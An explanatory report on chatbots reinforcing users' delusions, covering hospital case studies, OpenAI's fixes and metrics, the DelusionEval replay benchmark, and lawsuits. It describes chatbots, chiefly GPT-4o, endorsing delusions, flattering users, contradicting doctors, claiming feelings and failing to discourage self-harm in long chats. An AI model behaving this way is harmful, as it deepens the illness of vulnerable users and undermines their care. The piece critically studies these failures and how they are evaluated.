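The study covers a single medical centre. According to Psychiatric News, clinicians there checked the records after noticing a rise in patients with AI-related delusions. Nobody has clinically validated the rating system. The records also miss anyone who never sought treatment or never told a clinician about the chatbot, so 28 is probably an undercount of affected patients. However, some of the 28 might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

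### Why the figures don't convert

| | The Journal | OpenAI | Bergson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Shared chats | Weekly users | Mental health patients |
| Sign counted | ChatGPT validates mystical or pseudoscientific beliefs | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Chatbot use judged to have worsened psychosis |
| Count | Dozens | About 560,000 | 28 |
| Drawn from | 96,000 chats, with just over 100 read | About 800 million users | 215,712 patients |
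| Period | May 2023 to August 2025 | One week | December 2022 to April 2026 |

Estimating how many people were affected from the Journal's chats would require knowing how many chats each person had and which ones they shared. To determine how many of OpenAI's users were harmed by ChatGPT, one would need to know what it wrote to them and how they would have fared otherwise. Nobody knows how many of the Vanderbilt patients used chatbots, or what share of the people harmed by a chatbot ever reach a psychiatric clinic.

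Bergson and colleagues are wrong to write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's 0.07%, which is more than five times as large. Even identical percentages would have meant little, because theirs describes patients over more than three years and OpenAI's describes users in a single week.

A Danish study provides such a match. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region, whose psychiatric services cover about 1.4 million people. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, they found 181 relevant notes on 126 patients, 38 of whom may have been harmed by using a chatbot. That is 0.07% of all the patients, the same as OpenAI's figure, but only by coincidence. The harms varied, and only 11 of the 38 had worsened delusions,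 or about 0.02% of all the patients.

The Danish team also found that notes mentioning potentially harmful chatbot use became more common over time. Aarhus University's *New research* uses the heading "Only the tip of the iceberg", and the data may miss many cases, since a case is recorded only if a patient mentions the chatbot and a clinician writes it down. But the increase could also reflect wider chatbot use and clinicians learning to ask about it.

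### The argument over the name

The term "AI psychosis" can be criticized for implying that AI directly causes the illness, and for describing something that may not be psychosis. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, raises the first objection in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* and prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis".

Morrin's team had reason for the other complaint. Morrin told Scientific American that the cases they analysed showed clear delusions but no hallucinations, disordered thought or other symptoms that would suggest a chronic disorder such as schizophrenia. "AI delusions", the term that Moore and colleagues prefer, would describe those cases better. Of the Vanderbilt patients, however, seven had schizophrenia, seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, and none had delusional disorder, a diagnosis for people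 whose main symptom is delusions. The Vanderbilt researchers had kept only patients with a psychotic diagnosis, while Morrin's team worked largely from press reports, so the two teams may have been looking at different kinds of people under the same label.

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, and two colleagues thought the label covered several distinct phenomena, so they proposed the four roles that the Vanderbilt team used. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), Torous said that an expected wave of patients never came. That counts against a very large effect but is compatible with the rise that Vanderbilt's clinicians noticed, which came to 28 patients in more than three years.

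Others think the label is useful despite its faults. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at Stanford, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that people had coined it in response to a real and worrying pattern of chatbots reinforcing delusions. In the same article, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said there was not yet enough empirical evidence to understand the pattern well, only "a lot of anecdotal stories". Wright was speaking in August 2025, before either hospital study appeared.

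### Cause, amplifier or symptom

Sarma compares heavy chatbot use to how one of his patients with bipolar disorder takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania and don't cause it. People entering a psychotic episode may likewise start talking to chatbots more, and talk about their delusions when they do. Sarma also thinks a chatbot might make an episode worse or bring it forward. He considers it unlikely that one could trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure.

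Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist behind the Danish study, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He now thinks they contribute significantly to consolidating grandiose and paranoid delusions. He told Aarhus University that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Stevie Chancellor, the computer scientist who linked chatbots' agreeableness to their training, goes further and says that AI "can spark the downward spiral", though it doesn't create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

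Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a case in which these possibilities were combined. A man in his 30s came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Drugs had brought on a manic episode. In the conversation excerpts the doctors had, the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

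The comparison with showers doesn't fit every case, because a chatbot that tells a psychotic man to distrust his doctors is doing more than keeping him company. But it is very hard to know how his illness would have gone without the chatbot. The hospital studies have the same gap, since neither compares patients with similar people who did not use a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, takes the strictest view, that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or even make it worse.

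That seems a little too strict for judging whether chatbots are likely to worsen psychosis. Chatbots have been shown to validate delusions, clinicians in two countries have judged that patients got worse while using them, and it would be surprising if constant agreement had no effect on someone already losing touch with reality. The evidence that chatbots start psychosis in healthy people is far weaker, consisting of individual reports and the three Vanderbilt cases in which the chatbot was described as a catalyst.

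Dated chat logs would help separate these explanations, because they could show whether heavy use began before or after a patient's symptoms. Sarma's group is inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to share their logs, and plans to compare the logs with what it knows about the patients' mental health.

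## What did OpenAI change, and did it work?

In tests, ChatGPT's newer models endorse delusions far less often than GPT-4o did. OpenAI retrained the model, added reminders to take breaks, and brought in clinicians to help define good replies and grade the models' answers. Most of the evidence that this worked comes from OpenAI, and the best outside test uses the chats of only 18 people. Nobody has measured whether fewer users now fall into delusional spirals.

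### The first week of August 2025

OpenAI acknowledged the problem on 4 August, two to four days before the Journal's article appeared. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote that there had been rare instances where GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The article quoted this admission, so the article can't have prompted it.

The break reminders started the same day. During a long session, a window would appear with a note that the user had been chatting for a while and a question about whether this was a good time for a break. One of its two buttons was labeled "Keep chatting". A reminder might help someone who has lost track of time, but it doesn't address what ChatGPT has been telling them. The gas station worker with the Orion Equation thought of taking a break without a reminder, and still came back with hundreds more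 questions.

OpenAI was still developing tools to detect signs of mental or emotional distress and setting up an advisory group of experts in mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. More than 90 physicians in over 30 countries had helped it write scoring guides for complex conversations. It had also hired a clinical psychiatrist for its safety team in March, according to the Journal excerpt on Slashdot.

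A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) welcomed all this as "surprising and encouraging news", but it overstated OpenAI's admission. According to the commentary, OpenAI conceded that its chatbot "is" too agreeable, but the company had used those words about the April update, which it had already withdrawn.

On 6 August, Nick Turley, the OpenAI vice president in charge of ChatGPT, held a briefing to announce GPT-5, which would replace GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. He said GPT-5 was less sycophantic.

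Anthropic announced a different kind of fix that day. It changed Claude's standing instructions, the text the model is given before a conversation begins, which a company can rewrite without retraining the model. Claude was now to point out politely any mistakes, missing evidence or unclear reasoning in a user's theory, rather than simply endorse it. If a user seemed to be experiencing mania or psychosis, Claude was to avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved. The first instruction seems better suited to the Journal's transcripts, because it applies to any weak theory and doesn't require Claude to judge whether the user is ill. Slashdot's excerpt includes no test results for either company's change.

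### Long conversations and the sleepless user

Three weeks later, on 26 August, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules.

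OpenAI also said its early safeguards had focused on acute self-harm, which left out other kinds of distress. It gave the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not recognize the danger, or might treat the claim as play, and exploring the idea with curiosity "could subtly reinforce it". Many of the users in the Journal's transcripts were probably more like this person than like someone asking for help, since people who believe they have discovered a new physics may be delighted.

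By then GPT-5 was the default. OpenAI reported that the model gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, and promised another update that would bring users like the driver back to reality.

### The October update

That update reached ChatGPT on 3 October, and OpenAI published its results on 27 October. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had contributed, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's replies. OpenAI also made it more explicit in its written rules that the model should not affirm ungrounded beliefs that might be related to mental distress.

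In OpenAI's sample conversation, a frightened user says that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT replies that no aircraft or outside force can do that, suggests breathing and grounding exercises, and encourages the user to talk to a professional or someone they trust. This reply is kind but still contradicts the user's belief, which ChatGPT's reply to the gas station worker did not do.

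OpenAI's headline claim was a fall of 65% to 80% in responses that fell short of its standards. The 80% was for emotional reliance on the chatbot. For psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, the company published three results:

| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated undesired responses in real traffic | GPT-5 as of 15 August | 65% fewer |
| Clinicians' ratings of 677 responses | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired |
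| Automated grading of over 1,000 conversations | GPT-5 as of 15 August | 92% compliant, up from 27% |

The most impressive-looking result, the jump from 27% to 92%, depends heavily on how OpenAI chose the conversations. It picked ones that were likely to draw out bad responses, and in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) it said it had built the test around cases its existing models were handling badly. The earlier GPT-5 was therefore bound to score poorly, and its 27% doesn't mean that it failed 73% of distressed users. Students retested only on the questions they got wrong will also score higher, even if none of them has studied. This effect probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but it makes the real improvement hard to measure.

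The test at least resembles a delusional spiral. In its documentation for the next model, GPT-5.1, OpenAI described the test cases as typically very long conversations in which a past model had already behaved badly. To do well, a model has to break with earlier replies that appear to be its own, which ChatGPT repeatedly failed to do when Allan Brooks asked for a reality check.

The 65% fall in real traffic is closer to what users experience, but OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate. The fall could have been from 20% of responses to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

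The clinicians' ratings are probably the best of the three measures, since people with relevant training made them, and they show the smallest gain. If the August improvement of 25% over GPT-4o and the October improvement of 65% over August's GPT-5 had been measured in the same way, together they would come to about 74%, compared with the 39% the clinicians found. The clinicians judged a different set of difficult conversations, so the figures don't contradict each other, but OpenAI's automated measures may show larger improvements than clinicians would find. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

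OpenAI also reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations involving self-harm and suicide. That result does not show how well the models handled a delusion that had built up over hundreds of messages.

### Replaying real chats to newer models

The most informative outside test is *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026). It used 589 stretches of real conversation, most of them about 20 messages long, from 18 people who had reported psychological harm. These came from the same logs as the earlier study of 19 users. For each user message, the researchers gave a newer model the original conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. GPT-5.1 then graded the replies for 16 behaviours. In earlier checks, its grades had matched the majority judgement of human raters about 80% of the time.

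Four of the behaviours formed a "delusional" category. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each one, with the original chatbots' replies for comparison.

| Behaviour | Original chats | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 85.4 | 36.7 | 1.2 |
| Misrepresents its sentience | 81.1 | 45.4 | 13.9 |
| Misrepresents its abilities | 86.0 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Brings in metaphysical themes | 92.6 | 80.6 | 41.1 |
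| All four together | 86.2 | 50.3 | 15.6 |

GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion outright. Most of its remaining 15.6% came from metaphysical themes, which can be fairly harmless, and claims about its own inner life, which may be harmful. When one user wrote that they had promised to make the chatbot feel things, GPT-5.4 replied that they had and added, "That changes everything." In response to the same message, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini said it didn't have feelings in the human sense.

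GPT-5.4 was also less sycophantic than GPT-4o. It ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 6.7% of replies, compared with 45.1% for GPT-4o. Across all five sycophantic behaviours the fall was smaller, from 35.5% to about 21%, partly because GPT-5.4 still gave plenty of praise and encouragement. That was no better than GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo also scored lower than GPT-4o in the delusional category, at 32.3%, so some of OpenAI's later progress on these measures reversed what had got worse between those two models.

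Among other companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions in 12.3% of replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32.1% and Grok 4.20 in 62.3%. The Claude figure doesn't measure the effect of Anthropic's instruction change, because the test didn't reproduce the standing instructions that companies give their chatbots.

None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use, because Moore and colleagues chose stretches of chat that contained harmful behaviour. That selection also makes the original chats look much worse than the GPT-4o rerun, even though GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies. The rerun also lacked the memory feature and standing instructions, which may explain some of the gap.

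The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is fairer, because both models wrote new replies to the same conversations. It might still put GPT-4o at a slight disadvantage, because most of those conversations came from its own failures. But Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have that disadvantage, and both did worse than GPT-4o in the delusional category. GPT-5.4's low score is therefore unlikely to be just a result of how the researchers picked the chats.

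The researchers also never fed a model's reply back into the conversation. If GPT-5.4 contradicted the user, the next test item still continued the original conversation, in which the chatbot had agreed. This method could make a newer model look worse than it is, since in real use it might have stopped the spiral early. It could also miss how small lapses would build on one another over weeks.

A separate experiment added 350 earlier messages to the usual 20-message history. Failures to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The figures appear to be for GPT-5.4, because they match its score on the main test. The result fits OpenAI's warning about long conversations, but the self-harm items came from only six people. The longer test also excluded conversations without 350 earlier messages to add, so part of the rise may be due to the different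 set of conversations.

Moore and colleagues estimated that each additional 100 messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after accounting for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. Many of the people in the logs exchanged far more than 100 messages.

OpenAI and Google helped fund the work. The findings are unflattering to Google, and OpenAI's newer models did well but not perfectly. The test also can't show which of OpenAI's changes helped, because GPT-5.4 differs from GPT-4o in far more than its handling of mental health.

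### What the later system cards add

Since GPT-5.1, OpenAI has tested for isolated delusions, psychosis and mania as a standard part of its pre-release safety review. It publishes the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. The results have not improved steadily, and GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model.

In the newer tests, a simulated user responds to what the model writes, which fixes one weakness of DelusionEval. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that entered ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol followed the mental health rules in 98.1% of its replies, compared with 99.1% for its predecessor, a difference that was not statistically significant. The self-harm score fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying it had seen no such increase in bad responses when it tried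 the model with real users.

A score of 98.1% still means about one bad reply in 50, and a user in a delusional spiral can receive more than 50 replies in a day. The rate of bad replies should be lower in normal use, because the test conversations are deliberately hard.

The following month, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, showed no significant change from their predecessors.

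The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that such scores measure only whether a model broke OpenAI's policy, when what matters is whether the reply helps or harms the user. This is a good objection, because a reply could avoid every forbidden statement and still leave a deluded person feeling dismissed and more attached to the belief. The scores also provide little information about sycophancy in general, which has no section of its own in the August card.

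### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to some of the people who liked it most while making its default model safer. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some had become attached to its people-pleasing style. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, although developers could still use it in their own products, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

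OpenAI (2026) justified this by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day and that newer models now offered the warmth and creativity people had missed. It did not present the change as a safety measure. At ChatGPT's size, 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people, all of whom had deliberately chosen the model with the worst record in this area.

The protests were part of a wider commercial problem. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* excerpts a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The newspaper found that experts agreed GPT-5 was safer, but that some users thought it cold. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal to raise daily active users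 by 5% by the end of the year.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and customers could soon choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot. A warmer chatbot doesn't necessarily encourage delusions again. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had made warmer in response to the complaints, was one of the two models that intervened more strongly as the conversation with the fictional Lee grew longer. But OpenAI still faced the pressure to please users that had helped to produce the sycophantic April update.

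### Lawsuits and the attorneys general

In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project announced lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had intensified users' delusions and suicidal thinking. When the Times investigated, OpenAI was facing five wrongful-death suits. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. Neither the plaintiffs' allegations nor the Times's count establishes that ChatGPT caused these harms.

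Moore and colleagues note that in December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states demanded that AI companies protect users against sycophancy and "delusional outputs". The letter was not a ruling that any company had broken the law. The letter and the November lawsuits came after OpenAI's October update, so they could not have prompted it.
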